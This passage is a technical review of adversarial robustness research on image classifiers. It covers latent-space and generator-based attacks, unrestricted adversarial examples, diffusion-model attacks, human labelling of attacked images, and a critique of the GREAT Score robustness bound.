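Latent severity, the distance an attacker has to move the code, increases with clean accuracy in every case. It has no visible relation to pixel severity, which varies more than fivefold. Latent adversarial accuracy follows clean accuracy less closely. The classifiers trained on augmented images and those trained on noisy images are almost equally accurate on clean photographs, but the noisy group scores 6.6 points lower under attack. Part of this gap may exist because the noisy group is already 1.2 points less accurate on rebuilt faces without any attack.

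The two latent measures can also disagree. On scenes, ordinary and noise-trained classifiers have nearly the same latent reconstruction severity (0.086 and 0.087), but their latent adversarial accuracy differs by 10 points. Across faces and scenes, pixel severity has a small positive correlation with latent severity and a negative one with latent adversarial accuracy. The journal version calls the relationship inconclusive and suggests that the two measures' different search strategies may be the reason. It still reports no evidence that raising pixel robustness raises latent robustness.

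Pixel robustness did change what successful attacks looked like. At similar distances in latent space, the images that fooled noise-trained classifiers were farther from their starting points in pixel space than those that fooled ordinary classifiers, which were often hard to tell from the originals. A latent attack on an ordinary classifier may therefore work partly through the same faint pixel patterns as a pixel attack, with the generator only limiting which patterns are available.

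Rebuilding a photograph also changes it far more than a pixel attack does. On average, the rebuilt faces differed from the real ones by 0.175 for women and 0.205 for men, while the noise-trained classifiers' pixel severity, measured on the same scale, is 0.0118. The latent test therefore examines the area around a similar face that is about 15 times as far from the photograph as the nearest pixel-space error.

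### The ImageNet case study

After digits, faces and scenes, the fourth case study is on ImageNet. Buzhinsky and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator that takes a 128-number code and a class, and tested four ordinary classifiers and a robust one from another team, whose training they do not describe. They had no encoder for BigGAN, so all the latent scores are for generated images. The table gives those for ε = 1:

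| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Pixel severity | Latent generation severity | Latent adversarial generation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 50.2% | 0.00041 | 0.062 | 23.0% |
| AlexNet | 49.5% | 0.00075 | 0.073 | 32.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 0.00061 | 0.094 | 39.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 72.2% | 0.00080 | 0.091 | 38.7% |
| Robust classifier | 52.2% | 0.01101 | 0.098 | 38.0% |

An attacker needs a pixel change nearly 14 times as large to fool the robust classifier as to fool the next best one. This advantage almost disappears when the attacker changes the generator's latent input instead, and Buzhinsky and colleagues conclude that the robust classifier is not very different from the others in latent space.

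The robust classifier looks better when its accuracy on clean images is taken into account. SqueezeNet and AlexNet are about as accurate as it is, and it clearly beats both of them on both latent measures. It also does as well as two networks that are 12 and 20 points more accurate. A comparison of five classifiers with different designs can't show whether robust training caused this, but the result doesn't fit the idea that latent robustness depends on clean accuracy alone.

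### Errors on and off the manifold

Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture them as a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image on that surface, and an off-manifold one is just off it. A generator's outputs approximate the surface, so changing its input code moves an image along the surface, while changing pixels freely usually moves the image off it.

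On this view, on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors. The data source could have produced the misclassified image, and a large enough test set would eventually have included it. Improving latent robustness then means reducing the test error, and a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust to pixel changes, because the two goals concern different inputs. Buzhinsky and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, though they call the explanation speculative. They suggest that accuracy measures how often random natural images fool a classifier, while latent robustness measures how easily an attacker can find such images.

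The geometry of random codes makes some link of this kind unavoidable. Let p be the share of codes that a classifier gets wrong. If the codes come from a standard normal distribution, the share of codes within an L2 distance r of an error is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The codes for faces have 511 entries, so the scaled radius of 0.1 is an L2 distance of 0.1 × √511, or about 2.26. The ordinary classifiers got 1.7% of generated faces wrong, and Φ⁻¹(0.017) is about −2.12. At least Φ(0.14), or 56%, of all codes would therefore be within the attacker's reach of an error. For the noise-trained classifiers, with 3.5% errors, the share is at least 67%. Latent adversarial accuracy could not exceed 44% for the ordinary classifiers or 33% for the noise-trained ones, however smooth their decision boundaries.

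These limits ignore the shrinking of the code and treat women's and men's faces alike, so they do not apply exactly to the published scores. They still show that a difference of under two points in accuracy can become a difference of 11 points in the best possible latent robustness. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived upper bounds on the robustness of any classifier for data from a smooth generative model. If the generator is smooth, codes that are close together produce images that are close together.

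### Where pixel attacks go

If ordinary attacks mostly move images off the manifold, adversarial training will mostly teach a network about off-manifold images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) tests where attacks go by comparing the usual, unrestricted PGD attack with two restricted versions. One may move only along a flat local approximation of the manifold, and the other only at right angles to it. Attacks along the manifold had to go 3.6 times as far as unrestricted PGD on MNIST, 6.2 times as far on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as far on ImageNet. Attacks at right angles had to go only 1–3% farther than unrestricted PGD, so unrestricted PGD must also have moved at nearly right angles to the manifold.

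Part of the difference may arise because the attacker has fewer directions to move in. For a linear score whose weights point in a random direction, restricting the attacker to k of n directions multiplies the distance to the boundary by about √(n/k). On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 directions, a manifold of about 80 dimensions would give a factor of 6.2 even if the classifier were just as sensitive along it as elsewhere.

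Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found the directions in which the training images of each CIFAR-10 class vary most and least. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy against an attack limited to the 500 most variable directions, and 22% against one limited to the 500 least variable. With equal numbers of directions, those closer to the manifold did more damage. But 500 straight directions only crudely approximate the manifold, since most combinations of them don't look like any object.

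For an adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under the two kinds of attack, this time restricted to 1,000 directions each. An attack that can use every direction should do at least as much damage at the same radius, but they report a higher accuracy of 73.22% under that attack. The figures are inconsistent unless the restricted attacks had a larger radius. They are weak evidence for the claim that adversarial training protects less well along the manifold.

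### PGD-trained networks under latent attack

Latent attacks through a generator provide stronger evidence. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) avoided the gap between real and rebuilt images by using only rebuilt ones. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. They then found the latent code that best reproduced each of these photographs and each of 7,200 test photographs. The rebuilt images form a dataset called On-Manifold ImageNet, and the generator can produce every one of them exactly.

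They trained networks with the same architecture in four ways: without attacks, with PGD on the pixels at L∞ radius 4/255, with PGD on the codes, and with both. Xiao and colleagues did the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with generators that receive the class as an input. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under each kind of PGD:

| Dataset | Attacks in training | Clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
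|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | None | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
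| On-Manifold ImageNet | Pixel | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Latent | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against one kind of attack gives little protection from the other. Pixel training raised accuracy under pixel PGD by 39 to 92 points, but accuracy under latent PGD by only 5 to 7 points. Latent training made no useful difference to accuracy under pixel PGD on any dataset. The small gain from pixel training appeared on all three datasets, though both papers describe the result as a complete failure to transfer. On CIFAR-10 the gain came with an 11-point loss in clean accuracy, so higher clean accuracy can't be the cause.

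The table doesn't support Xiao and colleagues' further claim that latent attacks are more powerful than pixel attacks. They base it on the lower accuracy that latent attacks leave on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their ImageNet figures are almost all identical to those of Lin and colleagues, so they aren't a second test. The latent radius was 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, and none of these has a natural equivalent among pixel radii. A small enough latent radius would have reversed the ranking, so only comparisons between networks under the same attack are safe.

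The clean scores also give mixed evidence for the idea that latent robustness is a form of generalisation. On On-Manifold ImageNet, latent training raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10%, and a version with a one-step attack raised it to 80.77%. Lin and colleagues cite similar gains from earlier work on handwritten characters, clothing and faces. On CIFAR-10, however, latent training lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points. The generator is a likely reason. If its CIFAR-10 images are noticeably unlike the real ones, a network trained on them learns the wrong distribution. On-Manifold ImageNet avoids this mismatch because its training and test images come from the same generator.

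Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, altered the activations inside a generator instead of its input. Changes to early layers affect coarse features, and changes to later layers affect finer ones. They found that adversarial training on pixels was counterproductive against coarse changes. This contradicts the small gains under latent PGD, but those gains may come from fine features, since a change to a StyleGAN code can affect both coarse and fine ones.

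All these scores assume that the altered images still belong to their original class. Xiao and colleagues chose their latent radii by the quality of the resulting images and relied on the class input to keep the label unchanged. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a classifier is wrong when it changes its answer, because the sex of a person who does not exist is not well defined. They suggest having people label the altered images. If people see a different class in some of them, the true latent robustness of every network in the table is higher than its score.

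## Searching a generator for images that fool a robust classifier

A latent attack starts from one image and may move its latent code only a set distance. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) searched for any image that people recognise and a robust classifier gets wrong, whether or not it resembles a test image. In their example, an attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but one who makes a new sign can also choose its font and size, as long as drivers still recognise it.

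### Adding people to the definition

Song and colleagues use an oracle o, a function that returns the label people would give. It covers only the set O of images that look realistic to people, so random noise has no label. With f for the classifier and T for the test images, they define two sets:

- Norm-bounded adversarial examples: all x in O for which some x′ in T satisfies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).
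- Unrestricted adversarial examples: all x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x).

Every norm-bounded adversarial example satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), so it is also an unrestricted one, but some unrestricted examples are not norm-bounded. A test image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack is an unrestricted example. By itself it isn't a norm-bounded one, because the norm-bounded definition starts from a correctly classified image. The digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues, which people label differently after the change while the network's prediction stays the same, are also unrestricted examples. They lie inside the ball but don't count as norm-bounded examples because they violate the condition o(x′) = o(x).

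Any classifier with less than perfect accuracy therefore has unrestricted adversarial examples, so it is more useful to measure how easily an attacker can produce them than to show that they exist.

### The search

The generator g(z, y) takes a code z and a class y. It is an AC-GAN, a GAN that trains together with an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to predict the class of real and generated images. To find an 8 that f reads as a 3, the search adjusts z to minimise

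L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

- L₀ = −log f(3 | g(z, 8)). This falls as the classifier under attack becomes more confident that the image is a 3.
- L₁ is the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over the entries of the code, where z⁰ is the random code at the start. With ε = 0.1, an entry that moves from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 0.15 to the sum, and one that moves to 0.58 adds nothing. Without this term, the search might end at the same image every time.
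- L₂ = −log c(8 | g(z, 8)). This falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the image is still an 8.

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the search takes 500 gradient steps from each start. If f does not classify the image as "3" by then, the search draws a new z⁰ and repeats until it finds an error. A second version also adds pixel noise to the generated image, up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets.

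Song and colleagues explain the attack's success by applying the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to the generator's input code instead of the pixels. They also argue that when f disagrees with the intended class, f is more likely to be wrong than the generator. This second argument assumes networks with independent random weights, and asking people what the images show gives much better evidence.

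Khoshpasand Foumani (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks*, criticizes the third term because different networks tend to make the same mistakes on adversarial examples. A search that requires the auxiliary classifier c to be right will miss images that fool both c and the target classifier, which may be a large share. The thesis instead trains a separate GAN for each class, as Fijalkow and Gupta did. The criticism applies less directly to the MNIST results because Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in all of those runs, though the auxiliary classifier still influenced what their generator learned to produce.

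### What the success rate measures

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image. They could pick a class or "N/A", and the majority decided. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels.

The table gives the results for three adversarially trained networks. An attack through the generator counts as successful if the majority saw the intended class.

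| Network | Clean accuracy | Success of norm-bounded attack | Success through the generator | With added pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, women or men | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The MNIST network's two attack success rates, 10.4% for PGD and 85.2% for generated images, have different denominators, so they don't show that it is eight times as vulnerable to generated images. The 10.4% is the share of test digits on which the best published attack of the time succeeded. The search for generated images discards every start that doesn't fool the classifier, so the 85.2% is the share of apparent failures that people confirmed. On randomly drawn GAN digits, without a search for errors, the same network rarely fails.

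Suppose the search fools one network from nearly every starting point and another from one in a thousand. If people accept 85% of the resulting images in both cases, both networks score 85%. A better generator would also raise the score, even if the classifier stayed the same. Song and colleagues do not report how many starting points their search needed. The share of starting points that lead to a confirmed error within a fixed number of steps would be more informative about the classifier.

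The results show that a network with high robust accuracy can still make easily recognisable errors that an attacker can find. The search produced 100 images for every pair of intended and target digits, 9,000 in all, and people confirmed most of them.

### Why a certificate can survive the attack

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness. For the stronger network, the proof sets an upper limit of 5.8% on the share of digits that any norm-bounded attack at radius 0.1 can get misclassified. The search generated 10,000 digits that this network misread, and people confirmed the error for 88.8% of them. For the other network, the upper limit was 35.0%, and people confirmed the error for 86.6% of the generated digits.

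The generated digits don't contradict the certificate. Like any proof of local robustness, it covers only small balls around particular digits, and the generated ones are new. Song and colleagues say the defence isn't broken, because they used a different threat model. The proof doesn't show that the network classifies handwriting reliably in general.

The generator was also less reliable for 1s than the average suggests. For the stronger network, people confirmed only 57.3% of the 1s, compared with 81.4% to 96.3% for the other digits. A 1 is often a single stroke, so a small change to its shape may make it look like something else.

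A norm-bounded attack can reach a similar success rate if its radius is large enough. PGD at radius 0.2 fooled the stronger network 83.5% of the time, but its digits were easier to spot than the generated ones. When people saw a PGD digit next to a real one, they picked out the PGD digit in 87.6% of cases. They picked out generated digits in 78.2% of cases, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

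### Do the same images fool other networks?

Song and colleagues took the confirmed images that fooled the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and gave them to other classifiers:

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated images | Generated images with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
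| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Weaker certified network | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Stronger certified network | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The attacked network scores 0% on these images by construction, but an ordinarily trained copy gets 95.1% of them right, so most of them are evidently not difficult digits. The search found errors specific to one set of weights, and a second adversarially trained network shares few of them. The ordinary networks' lower accuracy in the last column may come largely from the noise itself, which can reach 0.3 per pixel.

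Song and colleagues did not run the same search against the ordinary copy of the network to compare the effort required, so the images don't show that adversarial training made the network worse at recognizing digits. The search would probably have succeeded against the ordinary copy too.

Reznik and colleagues searched a GAN's codes and found 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagree. These images allow a more balanced test. If people chose between the two networks' answers, each choice agreed with exactly one network, so the pair's average score had to be near 50%. It is more informative to test each network on images that separate two other networks. On those images, all four networks predicted people's choices better than chance but worse than the majority opinion of other people did. The same was true of 17 further networks from RobustBench that had played no part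 in making the images. Robust classifiers therefore share some errors on generated images, and each also makes errors of its own.

### A contest with no limits on the attacker

In September 2018, a group mostly from Google proposed a contest that would replace success rates with a stricter test. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, asked for a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, under these rules:

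- A defender publishes the whole classifier, including its weights. It answers "bird" or "bicycle", or it abstains.
- To enter, it must answer at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures and get all of those answers right.
- An attacker may submit any picture. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models.
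- The attack succeeds if every human judge gives the picture one label and the classifier gives it the other. The defender may appeal.
- A single success breaks the defence. The first defence to last 90 days wins half of the prize money.

These rules avoid the problem of the denominator, since one confirmed error is enough to defeat a defence. They are also more lenient than they look, because the classifier may abstain on every strange picture an attacker sends, and the judges throw out anything ambiguous, such as a bird riding a bicycle. If a defence survived, that would show only that nobody had found an error in 90 days, and would not guarantee that none exist.

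The organisers began with a warm-up that used fixed attacks. It included 1,000 images altered within an L∞ ball, 1,000 rotated or shifted images and 100 images altered by an L2 attack. The contest's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each network's accuracy on the 80% of images where it is most confident. An ordinary ImageNet network scored 1.6% on the L∞ images and 4.0% on the L2 images. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on every set.

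In an April 2020 status note, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, the organisers promised to check this entry and launch the full contest. The full contest apparently never opened, and as of December 2025 nobody had changed the *unrestricted adversarial examples* code since September 2020. The perfect score is therefore no evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to fit the fixed attacks and fail against others.

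### Steering a diffusion model

Song and colleagues kept to digits and faces partly because workers could label them easily. Diffusion models have since extended the search to animals, vehicles and ImageNet photographs. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, describe one such method, ScoreAG. At each denoising step it does the following:

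1. Predict the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy image xₜ.
2. Give this prediction to the classifier and compute how xₜ would have to change to make a chosen wrong class more likely.
3. Add that direction, multiplied by a strength s_y, to the normal denoising direction for the intended class.

The step follows ∇log p(xₜ | class) + s_y · ∇log p(f(x̂₀) = wrong class | xₜ). With s_y = 0 the model draws random images, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was about as accurate on these as on real ones. Its accuracy dropped substantially at s_y = 0.125. At s_y = 1.0 it was less accurate than guessing, but the images had visibly deteriorated.

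ScoreAG can also alter an existing photograph, using an extra term with strength s_x to pull the result towards the original. In one ImageNet example, it removed a small fish near a tiger shark, and the classifier's prediction changed to another kind of shark. The L∞ distance between the two images was 188/255. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes a similar attack that takes an ordinary denoising step and then shifts the result towards the wrong class.

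Kollovieh and colleagues used the version that alters photographs on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table compares it with a strong form of PGD at L∞ radius 8/255 or L2 radius 0.5, whichever the network was trained for:

| Network | Norm in training | Clean | Norm-bounded attack | ScoreAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, modified loss | L∞ | 92.16% | 68.43% | 47.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | L∞ | 92.44% | 68.04% | 45.33% |
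| WideResNet-70-16 | L∞ | 93.25% | 71.42% | 41.52% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | L∞ | 93.27% | 71.82% | 38.87% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | L2 | 95.16% | 83.88% | 38.49% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L2 | 95.54% | 85.28% | 41.37% |

These figures are accuracies over a set of test images, so they measure how often the attack works, unlike the success rates of Song and colleagues. Among the four L∞ networks, the two large ones are about three points more accurate than the small ones under the norm-bounded attack, but four to nine points less accurate under ScoreAG. The two L2 networks don't show this reversal. Six networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a gain in robust accuracy under a norm-bounded attack does not always carry over to ScoreAG.

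The scores assume that people would still give the altered pictures their old labels. Sixty people labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images for Kollovieh and colleagues, 50 of each kind, and the majority decided:

| Images | Majority gives the intended label |
|---|---|
| Real | 100% |
| Real, altered to fool the classifier | 94% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% |
| Generated to fool the classifier | 70% |

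As with generated digits, label errors were more common among the apparent failures (30%) than among images generated without an attack (6%). Both figures are rough because each group had 50 images.

The 94% figure for altered photographs may not apply to the robust networks, because it comes from weaker settings and apparently from an ordinary classifier. Robust networks usually take larger changes to fool, and 28% of the attacked images that fooled the record-setting network of Bartoldson and colleagues no longer matched their labels. Even so, label errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. ScoreAG lowers the accuracy of the RaWideResNet by 54.4 points. If 30% of the successful attacks were invalid, its accuracy would be about 55%. About 60% would have to be invalid for its accuracy to reach the 71.82% of the norm-bounded test.

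The gap is wider on ImageNet photographs. ScoreAG reduced the accuracy of two robust networks to 2.5% and 4.1%, while the strongest norm-bounded attack in the comparison, at radius 4/255, reduced it to 46.5% and 59.1%. Kollovieh and colleagues did not ask people to label these images.

Such figures depend heavily on the set-up, so success rates from different studies can't be compared directly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three other diffusion attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. DiffAttack fooled it on 45.2% of them, ACA on 42.8% and AdvPP on 8.1%. In the earlier tests by Kollovieh and colleagues, DiffAttack and ACA reduced a related robust network's accuracy to 6.0% and 4.6%. The two studies used different networks and photographs, and possibly different attack settings.

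### Who decides the true label?

Researchers disagree about what people should have to confirm. Song and colleagues require only that a majority of workers confirm an image's class, while the 2018 contest required unanimity. In Song and colleagues' study, all five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset, so success rates of 84% to 91% would have fallen to 55% or less under the contest's rule. The MNIST network would still have failed the contest's test, because one image is enough to fail it.

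Fazlija and colleagues add the condition that people must rate the altered image about as likely to be unmodified as a real photograph, as well as give it its old label. Their definition excludes images made from scratch, since there is no original to compare them with. They showed 346 people real and altered pictures and asked them to rate each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested six attacks, the three diffusion attacks and three that change colours, and none produced images rated within the permitted 0.2 points of the real photographs. AdvPP came closest, at −0.52 against 0.59 for the real photographs, and it also fooled the network least often.

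How much it matters that a picture looks unaltered depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a picture past a suspicious moderator needs it to look untouched, while someone making a fake stop sign only needs drivers to see a stop sign. The ratings also don't show whether the pictures kept their original class, because participants judged how real they looked and did not name the object. According to Fazlija and colleagues, ACA's pictures only vaguely resemble the originals, so some of those counted as successful attacks may no longer show the original class.

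Other work uses no human labels. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the new picture is "naturally similar" to the original photograph but the classifier no longer gives it the original's label. This definition can count the changed label as a mistake even when the picture now shows a different object. Kollovieh and colleagues found no human check of the images' meaning in any of the unrestricted attacks they compared with their own, and they argue that such a check should be standard.

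Cost is the reason for skipping it. A study using the method of Fazlija and colleagues has 50 people rate 100 pictures each and costs about £215, or just over 4p per rating. At that price, the 45,000 votes on the 9,000 MNIST images of Song and colleagues would cost roughly £1,900, although naming a digit probably takes less time. The contest limited each team to ten attacks a day because people had to check them. Computing adds to the cost because ScoreAG needs about 79 seconds per ImageNet picture on an A100 graphics processor, while the strong form of PGD needs less than two.

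Using an AI model as the judge is much cheaper. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could rate all 2,966 altered pictures from one attack for $4.90. It recognised 89% to 95% of the altered pictures from four attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP, the two diffusion attacks whose pictures people also found hardest to spot. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The objection to Song and colleagues' auxiliary classifier would still apply, because the evaluator would miss any mistake shared by the judge and the classifier being tested.

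Human labels for generated images are also harder to reuse than test-set labels. The images that fooled one MNIST network rarely fooled a copy of it trained in the ordinary way, so testing a new classifier properly means running the search again and paying people to vote on the labels of the new images.

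## Average distance to an error: the GREAT Score

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, NeurIPS 2024) proposed a measure that estimates how far the average image is from an error, using only the classifier's confidence on generated images. It requires no search for errors and no human labels.

### The mean smallest change

Let Δmin(x) be the L2 distance from image x to the nearest error, which is zero if the classifier already gets x wrong. Li, Chen and Ho define the global robustness of a classifier f as the mean of this distance over all images that the data source could produce:

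Ω(f) = E[ Δmin(x) ]

Fijalkow and Gupta use the same term for a condition on latent codes, with a radius and a permitted share of failures. The definition here has neither parameter, because it measures distance in pixel space and averages over all radii. Ω is the area under 1 − R(ε), where R(ε) is the robustness curve.

An average can hide large differences between images. Suppose one classifier gets half of its images wrong without any attack, and it takes a change of size 1 to cause an error on each of the rest. For a second classifier, it takes a change of size 0.5 on every image. Both have a mean distance of 0.5, but at radius 0.4 the first has a robust accuracy of 50% and the second 100%.

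Attacks can give only an upper bound on Δmin. Li, Chen and Ho wanted a lower bound, a distance within which no attack can succeed.

### Confidence in place of distance

For an image G(z) of intended class c, they define a local score:

g(G(z)) = √(π/2) · max( f_c(G(z)) − the highest f_k(G(z)) among the other classes, 0 )

Here f_k is the classifier's confidence in class k, between 0 and 1. The difference between the two confidences is the margin, and √(π/2) is about 1.253. If a classifier gives a generated image of a cat 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", its second choice, the margin is 0.5 and the local score is 0.63. A misclassified image scores 0, and no image can score more than 1.253.

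The GREAT Score is the average of g over many generated images. For each image, the evaluator picks a class at random, draws a code, generates the image and runs the classifier on it once. The method uses no attacks or gradients, so it also works on a black-box service that returns confidences.

Li, Chen and Ho chose generated images because a fixed test set may not represent the data source. They ranked ImageNet networks by AutoAttack on 10,000 random test images, and this ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking on all 50,000. This is a reason to use more images, real or generated, but their own experiments use only 500.

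### Rankings of robust networks

*GREAT Score* tested 17 CIFAR-10 networks, which RobustBench ranks by AutoAttack accuracy at L2 radius 0.5, on images generated by StyleGAN2. The table shows seven of these networks under the names used in the paper, with training data as listed in its 2022 workshop version.

| Network | Extra training images | RobustBench | AutoAttack, generated images | GREAT Score | Calibrated GREAT Score |
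|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | Real | 82.32% | 87.2% | 0.507 | 1.216 |
| Gowal_extra | Real | 80.53% | 85.6% | 0.534 | 1.213 |
| Rebuffi_70_ddpm | Generated | 80.42% | 90.6% | 0.451 | 1.208 |
| Gowal | None | 74.50% | 86.4% | 0.124 | 1.116 |
| Sehwag_R18 | Generated | 74.41% | 88.6% | 0.236 | 1.135 |
| Augustin2020Adversarial | Real | 72.91% | 85.2% | 0.569 | 1.199 |
| Ding2020MMA | None | 66.09% | 77.6% | 0.112 | 0.909 |

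Across all 17 networks, the published rank correlation between the uncalibrated GREAT Score and RobustBench is 0.66, so the two rankings agree, but only loosely. Augustin2020Adversarial, for example, ranks 13th on RobustBench and second by GREAT Score.

The published scores for generated images give a correlation of 0.62, not the reported 0.6618. The scores for 500 real test images, listed in an appendix, do give 0.6618, so the two sets may have been mixed up. Either way, the generated images did not produce a better ranking than the real ones.

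Calibration raises the correlation to 0.90. It changes the formula that turns a network's raw class scores into confidences, and adds a temperature, a number that divides the scores beforehand. A low temperature pushes softmax confidences towards 0 and 1. Li, Chen and Ho tried four formulas, some using a sigmoid, which converts each class score separately to a number between 0 and 1. They searched for the temperature at which the networks' order best matched their order by average attack distance, using the attack of Carlini and Wagner. The best results for each formula were very different:

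| Formula | Rank correlation with RobustBench |
|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature | −0.50 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with temperature | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid with temperature | 0.71 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax with temperature | 0.90 |

With the first formula, less robust networks tended to score higher. Li, Chen and Ho adopted the last formula because it gave the best result on these same 17 networks, so 0.90 is probably too optimistic for new networks. Calibration also requires attacking every network in the comparison, which the method was supposed to avoid.

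On five ImageNet networks, the GREAT Score's rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.8. A table caption gives 0.9, but the scores in that table give 0.8, as the text does. A random order of five networks would match or exceed that correlation about one time in 15. The comparison also mixes norms, because RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet and Li, Chen and Ho used the L∞ ranking.

The GREAT Score paper reports a speed-up of roughly 800 to 2,000 times over AutoAttack, although its table of running times implies about 450 to 1,800. For Rebuffi_70_ddpm, AutoAttack took 61 seconds per image and the GREAT Score took 0.034 seconds. At those rates, 500 images would take about eight and a half hours with AutoAttack and 17 seconds with the GREAT Score.

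### The claimed lower bound

*GREAT Score* presents a theorem that the score is a certified lower bound on Ω for images from the generator. If that were true, a score of 0.5 would prove that the average generated image is at least 0.5 away from an error, whatever attack anyone invents. The proof goes as follows:

1. Treat the margin as a function h of the latent code, so that h(z) is the margin at the image G(z). Its values lie between 0 and 1.
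2. Shift every code by the same vector δ. A known result for normally distributed codes limits the effect on the average margin: | E[h(z + δ)] − E[h(z)] | ≤ √(2/π) · ‖δ‖.
3. Apply this limit to the average margin at G(z) + δ, the original images with their pixels shifted by δ.
4. Conclude that the average margin stays above zero for any δ shorter than √(π/2) · E[h(z)], which is the GREAT Score, and that no smallest successful change can be shorter than this.

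The third step is wrong. In the second step, h(z + δ) is the margin at G(z + δ), the image the generator produces from a shifted code. That image is different from G(z) + δ, and a code and an image usually don't have the same number of entries. The limit applies only to changes in the code, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes pixels.

A simple example shows that the theorem itself is false. Let an image be a single number between 0 and 1. The generator always draws 0.49 for class A and 0.51 for class B. The classifier answers A with full confidence below 0.5 and B with full confidence above it. Every margin is 1, so the GREAT Score is 1.25. But a change of just over 0.01 flips the classifier's answer for either image, so the true mean distance is 0.01. A smooth classifier whose confidence in B rises very steeply around 0.5 gives almost the same result.

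The fourth step has a separate flaw, because it considers one shift δ for all images, whereas Δmin lets the attacker change each image differently. For example, if a generator outputs its code unchanged, and the code is one normally distributed number, then shifting the code is the same as shifting the image. If the classifier separates negative from positive numbers with full confidence, the score is again 1.25, but the mean distance to the boundary at zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Correcting the third step alone would therefore not make the theorem true.

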